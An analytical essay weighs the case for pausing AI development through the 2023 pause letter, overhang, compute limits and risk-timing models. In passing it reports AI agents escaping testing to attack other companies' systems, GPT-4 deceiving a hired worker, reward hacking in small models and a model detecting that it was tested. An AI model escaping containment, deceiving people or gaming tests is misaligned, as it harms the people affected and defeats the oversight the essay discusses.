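In *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. If she falls now she may break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

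They apply the same reasoning to AI, with four premises:

- Certain failure: an AI safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- Getting worse: the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- Comparison: AI will probably be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they do not.
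- Common decency: people should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not adopt the safety measures. The authors do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because those precautions do not lead to more dangerous instruments or burglars.

The argument includes a risk that the ten-developer example leaves out. A safety measure that delays a failure may mean the failure happens when the AI system is far more powerful. If a system has a 5% chance of failing each year, the average wait for a failure is 20 years. Halving that chance extends the average wait to 40 years.

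Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. For this reply to work, safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Making disasters less frequent is not enough, since a longer wait could mean a worse disaster. The paper gives two reasons to doubt that safety can improve that quickly: every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety requires great precision, while destruction does not. Even if AI strengthened defence and attack equally, a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

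Eventual failure is not certain if safety improves quickly enough. For example, if the yearly chance of failure starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing stays below 2%. But if the possible damage doubles every year while the chance halves, the expected harm in each year stays the same. The optimistic case therefore requires very rapid improvement in safety, and there was little sign of it in METR's 2026 reviews.

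Mitigators accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net does when a climber falls. The paper argues that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. But it concedes that handles fixed to the rock, which would both help the climber up and give her something to grab as she fell, "could be a great idea". Many actual safety measures resemble handles more than chalk. Barak, for example, puts detection ahead of prevention, because monitoring can reveal dangerous uses before they cause large-scale damage. The paper's argument therefore does not apply to many useful measures, though mitigation does not refute all of it.

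Holists say that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. The authors discuss three versions:

- People might learn more from a serious failure than from a trivial one. The authors reply that their reasoning applies again to every later climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly. They admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a serious first failure would end all climbing.
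- The benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe. They consider this a gamble on effects that nobody can predict.
- If catastrophe is coming anyway, people should still prevent smaller disasters on the way. In their example, terrorists plan to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right. The authors agree about the example but doubt that an AI catastrophe is certain, and they add that apparent safety could attract money and bring the catastrophe forward. They accept that the overall effect is complicated.

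The choice between pausing and continuing depends most on whether people can learn from AI failures. *AI Survival Stories*, a related paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, suggests that people who hope for a ban should use AI accidents to win support for it. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training after the incidents of 2026, which shows that developers can react to mild failures without waiting for mass deaths. If people can learn enough from mild failures, a safety measure that hides them could do harm, while one that detects and reports them would help.

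One reader commented that the paper overlooks the main safety measure that people such as Yudkowsky propose, which is to stop development. Unlike chalk, a pause keeps the climber at four feet, provided that no overhang builds up in the meantime. The comparison premise therefore fails for a lasting halt. The paper does mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of its argument.

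## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI company to pause development beyond GPT-4's level for six months. The companies did not pause, but the letter started a debate about what a pause would achieve. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is now relevant to that debate.

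### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

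Companies could keep selling their existing models and continue most research. During the six months, they would work with independent experts to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The rules would ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They would also help lawmakers create new regulators, track large collections of AI chips, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research.

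The letter gave no number for "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published soon afterwards, suggested measuring power by the total computation used in training. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so other companies could only estimate the threshold.

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms that Bengio signed. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. The institute soon counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total number of signatures later reached 31,810. The early list contained some false names, which the institute removed.

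The six-month length was a compromise. The institute argued that no other country could catch up in that time, but it admitted that the new rules and regulators would take longer to set up. It hoped that a pause would build political support for them.

### What the companies did

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, and no leading company paused in the following months. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, though it was still building on GPT-4. In May, Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model.

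Some signatories also went ahead with AI development. Musk had registered a new AI company about two weeks before the letter's date. He announced it as xAI in July and released its first model, Grok, in November. Stability AI, then led by signatory Emad Mostaque, released a set of language models in April.

No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in those six months, but this was not a pause. The signatories had asked companies to stop training, and at least Google was training a rival to GPT-4. OpenAI's delay in starting GPT-5 seems to have been its own plan rather than a response to the letter.

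Someone can want everyone to stop and still prefer to compete if nobody does, so Musk's behaviour was not necessarily hypocritical. The institute thought company leaders were in much the same position, wanting a pause but feeling pressure to keep going. A letter could not relieve that pressure because it gave no company reason to expect its rivals to stop. The episode therefore shows how little a voluntary appeal achieves, but it provides no evidence about what an actual pause would do.

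### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

Three months before the letter, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI dismissed slowing down too quickly. She described a double standard. Safety researchers had spent about fifteen years on the enormously ambitious project of trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet many of them rejected the idea of persuading people not to build a dangerous one because that would mean coordinating too many people.

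Grace was not sure that any particular slowdown was a good idea, but her first guess was that some form of slowdown probably was. She wanted people to examine the options before rejecting them all. Many were undramatic, such as researchers agreeing in advance on the conditions under which they would stop a line of work, or funders moving money from risky projects to safer ones.

She also disputed the belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Countries have largely avoided human cloning without much explicit coordination. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A technology can also be delayed without anyone objecting to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

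These examples show that restraint is common. The strep A ban supports Grace's case less well because it also shows that restraint can lead to many deaths. Few of her examples involved a technology that could give one company or country the kind of advantage many people expect from AI.

That last difficulty came up again in a September 2023 debate about pausing AI. A commenter, Gerald Monroe, offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful and useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. David Manheim, who had written in favour of international limits on AI, suggested human cloning and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He conceded that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. CFCs are probably the better example, since industry used them widely and had to switch to more expensive substitutes. But nobody has proposed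 a substitute for frontier AI that would satisfy a government afraid of falling behind.

### Would a pause starve alignment research?

The best-known reply to supporters of a pause came from that same debate. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe in three ways: by pushing research underground or to countries with looser rules, through its effect on alignment research while it lasts, and through its effect on AI capabilities after it ends.

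Her argument about research starts from the premise that engineers make complex things safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. A pause at GPT-4 would limit researchers to models that, in her view, were already fairly well aligned. Users could trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, but she counts that as a failure to resist manipulation, a weakness that well-meaning people share. Researchers would therefore have few new faults to study and would fall back on theory. Without experiments to refute bad theories, the field would come to accept them.

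Belrose thinks this has happened before. Until OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general AI system to study. They worked on theory and toy experiments, and she considers most of the results useless or misleading.

The comparison with research before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because researchers then had no capable language model to study. During a pause in 2023 they would have had GPT-4, which was only days old when the institute drafted its letter. The signatories wanted researchers to make existing systems safer and easier to understand. Researchers seem unlikely to have learned everything they could from GPT-4 in six months, though they might have in six years.

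Manheim called Belrose's claim that alignment research needs larger models "suspect", but he mainly argued that she had misunderstood the purpose of a pause. He thought a pause would be useful only if governments used the time to set up rules that would reduce risk afterwards. On that view, harm to alignment research would be a drawback of a pause but not a reason to reject it.

Later events partly support Belrose. Nobody could have used GPT-4 to study behaviour like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. But her argument is strongest against an early pause, because once models with those faults exist, a pause still leaves researchers plenty to study.

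### The jump when a pause ends

Belrose's argument about overhang has four steps:

1. A pause stops companies from training stronger models, but not from designing better chips. Neither the letter nor the main proposal of the campaign group PauseAI included a ban on chip research.
2. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.
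3. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this improvement at once, and capabilities jump.
4. A sudden jump leaves little time to find and correct faults in the new systems. If the jump is large enough, people may get only one attempt.

She adds that lifting the pause gradually would help only in part, and that governments would probably do it badly.

The figures in the second step are for pauses of ten and twenty years. Over six months, the same rate gives 2^(0.5/2.5), or about 1.15, so chips would provide roughly 15% more computation per dollar. Chip improvement alone is therefore a weak objection to the pause the signatories requested, although companies could also add to the overhang by buying more chips while they waited.

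Manheim agreed with Belrose that a temporary pause followed by the removal of all limits would make a sudden jump more likely, but he accused her of attacking a straw man because nobody was proposing one. In his plan, temporary measures would last until stronger international rules replaced them. Belrose replied that he could not assume those rules would arrive, and that without them the world would be left with the kind of pause she had described. On this point she was right about the letter, whose signatories asked for "at least 6 months" and did not say how the pause should end.

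A more recent answer, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), accepts that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. It argues that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. If the limits last, or governments relax them slowly, there may never be a sudden jump in progress.

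Suppose progress is steady and AI becomes dangerous in 24 months. If developers pause for six months and then immediately regain half the lost ground, they reach the dangerous level in month 27, three months later than without the pause. But three months' worth of progress arrives in one step, so nobody can study the stages in between. If developers regain all the lost ground, they reach the dangerous level in month 24 as before, and the pause only gives people more time with weaker models and less with stronger ones.

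Overhang is a stronger objection to a pause now than it was to the letter, because the danger of the jump in capabilities after a pause also depends on how capable models already are. After a short pause in 2023, the jump would have produced models somewhat better than GPT-4 but still far from catastrophic. The same jump from the models of late 2026 would be much more dangerous.

### How much progress comes from better methods

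Belrose focused on chips, but algorithms also improve during a pause. These include a model's design, how developers train it and how they select its data. If researchers keep finding better algorithms while large training runs are forbidden, the unused discoveries accumulate much as chips do.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to measure this. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then used a simple equation:

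C = *k* log F + *b*

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, *k* is how much capability rises with more computation, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

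The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. With computation held fixed, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3, a little over half. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of progress due to algorithms higher, at perhaps 60% to 80%.

The table compares the two sources of overhang, assuming both trends continue at full speed during the pause. Each figure is how many times more a developer could get from the same chip budget or the same amount of computation.

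| Length of pause | From better chips | From better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| One year | 1.3 | 6 |
| Two years | 1.7 | 36 |

Over short periods algorithms matter far more, so the danger Belrose described is real, but she was mainly wrong about where it lies. But the estimate is very uncertain. Depending on which of Meta's model families Ho and colleagues used, the yearly gain ranged from nothing to 50-fold. They also had to assume that algorithms help small and large training runs equally.

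Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave further evidence on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan wrote that most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years had come from better algorithms. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them were among the most capable in the world when released.

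Several US laws set the threshold for their frontier-model rules at 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single training run. In a discussion of the disclosure on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that its use of "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

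### What a limit on large training runs would miss

A pause based on training computation, as the institute suggested in 2023, would become weaker every month. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after six months a company could use the same amount of computation as GPT-4 and train a model equivalent to one with 2.4 times as much. The institute's proposed measure would allow such a model, even though the letter's wording, "more powerful than GPT-4", would forbid it.

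Governments could lower the threshold regularly, but they would have to know how fast algorithms were improving, and companies keep much of that secret. They could also limit a measure of the model itself, such as Pachocki's pretraining loss, but that would leave out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 机器之心. A loss limit set between those two models would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, even though o3 was more capable.

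Kaplan fears that such a limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning on smaller models, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. 机器之心 reports that among four recent Claude models, the larger ones showed less misaligned behaviour in automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

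Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would do more good than harm. But they worry that further reinforcement learning on existing models may be enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then find ways around the limit. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because a company could otherwise save up its discoveries and use them all when the limit ended, or have them stolen before then.

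Restricting that research is difficult because much of it needs little computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much computation was used to develop various methods found in leading open models. FlashAttention, which speeds up a central part of a language model, took about 6 × 10^20 operations. That is roughly 160,000 times less than 10^26, so a limit on large runs would not have restricted its development.

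There is also evidence that a limit on computation would slow algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Developers confined to small runs would gain less from such a method and might not notice its value. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, similarly model algorithmic progress as partly a result of spending on computation, so it slows when that spending slows. Their model excludes the possibility that worries many supporters of a pause, which is that AI could keep improving its own software without more chips.

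Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours applying the limit to all the chips a company uses for research, including those for small experiments. In his model, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Halving research computation would then cut the speed of progress by about 27%. If AI doubled research labour over the same period, progress would be about 7% faster than before. Even a strict limit on chips may therefore only hold the pace steady while AI takes over more of the research.

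A pause would have to cover reinforcement learning and research computation, as well as large training runs, to work as its supporters intend. The 2023 letter was aimed at a few companies doing a few very large runs, which outsiders might have been able to count. Enforcing a limit on thousands of small experiments would require inspectors with access to each company's internal systems.

### Was there anything to do with the time?

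Amodei, who now wants to slow development, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In September 2026 he wrote that the problem had always been what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes one or two extra years spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

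Amodei agrees with Belrose that alignment research needs capable models. He draws the opposite conclusion for 2026 because he thinks those models now exist and researchers have barely begun to learn from them.

A defender of the letter could dispute Amodei's description of GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute mentioned a test, documented by OpenAI, in which GPT-4 tricked a worker hired online into solving a CAPTCHA. Researchers had prompted it to do so, and the deception was minor, but it gave them something to study. Still, it was nothing like the behaviour of the agents at OpenAI in July 2026, and Amodei has the better case on alignment experiments.

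His question is easier to answer for the letter's other proposals. A government does not need an advanced model to hire inspectors, decide who pays for damage or make companies report large training runs. Amodei's own plan depends on such work, including outside evaluators inside companies and government support for agreements between them. If officials and companies had begun this work in 2023, they would have had three years of practice before agents started breaking into other companies' systems.

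They could have begun without a pause, though, and six months would not have been enough to finish. A halt might have added pressure, because companies that wanted to resume training would have had a reason to agree on rules quickly. But they could also have just waited for the six months to end.

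## Calculating what a twelve-month pause would gain and cost

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk from AI, but he gives no figure. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to calculate one by modeling how far a twelve-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe, by which he means a permanent loss of human control over AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead asks how many people would die while waiting for AI that might have saved them.

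### How risk builds up in Gan's model

Gan models the period between the point when AI can fully automate software engineering and the point when it outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. He takes his main figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

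The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in the world, so it builds up for as long as the model exists. Step hazard comes from creating a stronger model, and it depends on how much capability rises, however long that takes. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues. Together they give the danger in any month:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

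F is capability, which runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and speed is how fast F is rising. The state hazard is h, and the step hazard per unit of capability is k. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.386.

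In the model, a company developing AI at full speed uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety. A month of safety research at that level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. During a pause, the company can move the 50% to safety, which gives safety researchers eleven times as much computing power. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so the researchers learn only 2.16 times as fast.

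What researchers learn may not work on stronger models. In the mathematical model, a fraction e^(−*d*ΔF) of their knowledge remains useful after capability rises by ΔF. All of it remains useful if *d* is zero, while a *d* of 0.69 means that half of what they learn at the first milestone is still useful at the second.

### Where the 8.3% comes from

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, so Gan works backwards from another judgment by the AI Futures Project. The project thinks the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk. Gan treats this arrangement as equivalent to a twelve-month pause at the first milestone, then calculates the rate of learning that would produce the same fall.

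Gan assumes that a year's delay helps a great deal, so the model is not evidence that a pause would work. It is more useful for comparing different pauses.

### Starting at once or waiting

The table shows Gan's results for a twelve-month pause in which the company moves its research computing power to safety, then returns to its old pace. Starting "at once" means starting at the first milestone, which may not be today. The falls are in percentage points, from a starting value of 75%.

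| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that carries over | Fall if the pause starts at once | Best month to start | Fall with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 60.2 | 0 | 60.2 |
| Three times higher | All | 59.8 | 0 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | Half | 44.4 | 2.1 | 44.4 |
| Three times higher | Half | 44.8 | 9.2 | 47.9 |

In the first row, a year of faster learning raises S by about 2.23, which cuts all later hazard to 11% of what it would have been. H falls from 1.386 to about 0.15, plus 0.01 for the danger during the pause. The chance of catastrophe is then about 15%.

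Losing half of the knowledge subtracts roughly 15 points, whereas choosing the best start date adds at most 3. On these figures, whether safety methods will still work on stronger models matters more than exactly when to pause.

To compare start dates, Gan calculates what one more month of pause is worth:

value of a month = *m* × A − *w*

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the hazard of staying with the current model. With the usual 5% of computing power spent on safety, a one-month pause at the start lowers H by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Later pauses help less because less hazard remains to be prevented and the current model is more dangerous to keep. If productivity is constant and all knowledge carries over, a month of pause does more harm than good from about month 16.

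Starting the pause later can still be better, because researchers have stronger models to study and more of what they learn still applies to the final models. In the last row of the table, capability has covered only about 18% of its range by month 9.2. By then, safety research is about 22% more productive than at the start, and 57% of its results remain useful at the end instead of 50%. A pause at that point therefore leaves about 39% more useful knowledge for the final models than a pause at the start. The company gives up little protection by waiting, because three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months.

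Belrose similarly argued that alignment research needs capable models. In Gan's model, though, having better AI models to study does not justify waiting unless early knowledge also loses its value. If productivity triples and nothing else changes, month 0 is still the best time to start.

### Why a large fall in risk can still break the ceiling

A risk ceiling limits the hazard in any one month. The AI Futures Project suggests 1% per company as an example. Gan uses a combined ceiling of 4.92% a month for three companies, or about 1.6% each.

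At full speed, the monthly hazard climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20. The pause in the first row cuts the final figure to about 0.13, which is still more than twice the ceiling. Gan calculates that the pause would have to last 17.2 months to keep the last models under the ceiling. On the assumptions in the last row, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months. He limits the pause to twelve months because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up. Apart from that limit, his model does not cover displacement.

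Starting the pause later does not solve the problem, because at full speed the hazard passes the ceiling after 13.1 months, and a pause that starts after that is too late to prevent it. Even if the ceiling were tripled to 0.15 a month, a twelve-month pause under the last row's assumptions would work only if it started between months 13.5 and 15.8.

The ceiling is also a poor guide to total risk. The pause that breaks it leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would run a 77% chance. Gan suggests limiting cumulative hazard as a more direct way to control the total.

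The company can meet his ceiling by spending a year using all its computing power for safety work, then following its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can do the research it originally planned with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety work. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2%.

This works as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. If it could be less than 0.57 times as productive, no rule can guarantee both the ceiling and a delay of at most a year. The final model needs at least 4.05 units of safety knowledge, and below 0.57 researchers could not produce that much in the 30 months available, even with every chip the company owns.

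### What customers would lose

A year of safety research followed by the original 18-month schedule leaves customers without AI services for 30 months. Over five years, they lose 13% of the value they would have received. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, they lose 43%.

A version that gives up less spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then divides the computing power more evenly. It loses 4.1% of the five-year value and still meets the ceiling if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, but it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe instead of 2%. Gan reports the lost services and the risk separately and does not weigh one against the other.

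### Which assumptions matter most

The 75% starting risk is far higher than many other estimates. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the pause cuts hazard by the same proportion, a 10% risk falls to about 1.2%, a gain of about 9 percentage points compared with 60 in the table.

The productivity of safety research matters just as much. Gan also tests a pause after which the company returns to its full research effort. This pause lowers the 75% risk by 55 percentage points at the productivity he assumes, by 35 at half that productivity and by 21 at a quarter.

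Gan's treatment of overhang is more questionable. In his model, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company resumes with more computing power and passes through the dangerous stages faster. This follows from his assumption that a step up in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about overhang believe that faster steps are more dangerous, and Gan acknowledges that if they are disproportionately so, catching up after a pause could add risk. For the results in the table, he avoids the issue by assuming that the company returns to its old pace, which somebody would have to enforce.

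Gan also assumes that the danger ends at the second milestone, perhaps because AI that is still under human control at that point can help align its successors.

### Bostrom's comparison with deaths from other causes

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations for another paper.

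His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people would live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, so it does for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

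Few advocates of a pause want it to be permanent, so Bostrom's results on timing are more relevant. He assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die of other causes, and he calculates how long a delay would give people the most expected years of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
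|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress usually favours an early launch, because people gain little by waiting. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the risk soon becomes small. Long delays are mostly worthwhile when safety progress is between these extremes.

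Other assumptions change these figures. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. If people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lives, it rises to 8.4 years.

Bostrom prefers to develop the technology quickly and pause just before full use, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety to improve rapidly once researchers can study the finished system. In one example, that system is five years away, and safety improves at a rate of 5% a year until it arrives, then 70% a year for 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year. For this example, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends a pause of about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3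 years if it is 50%. If developers could skip the first five years, Bostrom would have them do so and then pause for 1.3 years at either level of risk.

Gan's main results favour an early pause because he counts the danger of a powerful model while its developer waits. Bostrom's main model counts AI risk only at launch, so a finished system can sit in the laboratory at no extra risk. He also considers that the world might become more dangerous around that time, and finds that this would shorten the best pause. A late pause is safe only if the developer can contain the finished system. The Hugging Face incident supports Gan here, since OpenAI was still testing the agents when they broke out.

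Bostrom does not claim that his calculations settle what governments should do. He warns that people may see a pause as pointless if it comes too early, that a national security exemption could push the work into military programmes, and that a temporary halt could become permanent.

### Finding the break-even point

Readers can test the trade-off with three numbers of their own:

- *P* is the chance of catastrophe if developers launch today.
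- *r* is the share of that risk that a year of waiting removes.
- *c* is the share of the benefits that a year of waiting loses.

If success counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0, the two choices are worth:

- launch now: 1 − *P*
- launch in a year: (1 − *c*) × [1 − *P*(1 − *r*)]

They are equal when *c* = *Pr* / (1 − *P* + *Pr*). Waiting is better if the yearly cost is below this figure.

| Risk today (*P*) | *r* = 10% | *r* = 25% | *r* = 50% |
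|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| 50% | 9% | 20% | 33% |

If the risk is 20% now and would fall by a tenth in a year, to 18%, launching now is worth 0.80 and waiting is worth 0.82 before accounting for deaths during the year. The 170,000 daily deaths add up to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. If *c* is 0.8%, waiting is worth 0.992 × 0.82, or 0.813, so waiting is better. Bostrom's model in effect sets the yearly death rate at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which lowers the value of waiting to 0.7995 and makes launching now very slightly better.

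His rate is about three times the real one because he spreads the 40 remaining years evenly, as if a child were as likely to die this year as an 80-year-old. This overstates the early harm of delay. Using the real rate of 0.8% in his formula raises the recommended wait in this example from 8 months to almost 11 years. That is too long, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait would still be several years.

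Binder weighed the same kind of trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. The table gives the same result when safety progress is slow. If a year's wait reduces a 5% risk by a tenth, it is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.5% of the benefits, and deaths alone are a larger loss than that.

A pause as effective as the one in the first row of Gan's results would remove almost 90% of the risk. If the risk today is 10%, such a pause is justified at a yearly cost of up to 9%. If safety research were a quarter as productive, the break-even cost would be about 4%, which is still more than either death rate. At a 1% risk, the break-even cost is about 0.9%, so the choice is close. Counting only deaths, a year's pause is therefore worthwhile if other developers wait too, unless the risk is already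 very low or safety research achieves little. Someone who expects AI to end poverty or greatly improve daily life should use a higher *c*.

### Whose future counts?

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds a case for acceleration in Bostrom's paper and calls that case "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to leaving out future generations, since people alive now care what happens to humanity after they die. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future ones, and that it is useful to work out what follows from a view many people take seriously.

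Anyone who counts future generations equally with the present one will set *c* close to zero. If civilisation could flourish for another million years, a year's delay loses about a millionth of that future's value, so a pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing everything by more than one in a million. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be right if they made humanity's survival more likely.

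Matthew Barnett, who opposes a long delay, argues that this reasoning depends on a moral premise its supporters seldom state. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but an AI that replaced humanity might build its own. If the members of that civilisation were conscious and lived well, an impartial observer would have to count their lives too. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he considers counting all conscious beings equally, giving special value to the human species, and putting people alive today first. He thinks only the second view clearly supports a long delay. He accepts that an impartial case for delay is possible, for example if AIs would not be conscious or would cause great suffering, but says its supporters rarely provide evidence for it.

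Barnett rejects the example's assumption that a takeover is worth 0. If a civilisation of AIs were worth half as much as a human one, preventing a takeover would gain half as much. For someone who gives a million future years equal weight, that only raises the fall in risk needed to justify the pause from one in a million to two in a million. The objection matters much more if the AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one, or more.

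One reply to Barnett is that a short delay does little harm compared with getting the long-term future permanently wrong. On this view, nobody knows whether AIs would have good values, so it is better to take the time to find out. Barnett answers that the same uncertainty could justify speeding up, because AIs might have better values than people do, and delay might lock in the worse human values. But people can end an unnecessary pause, as long as it has not become permanent, whereas they probably could not reverse an AI takeover.

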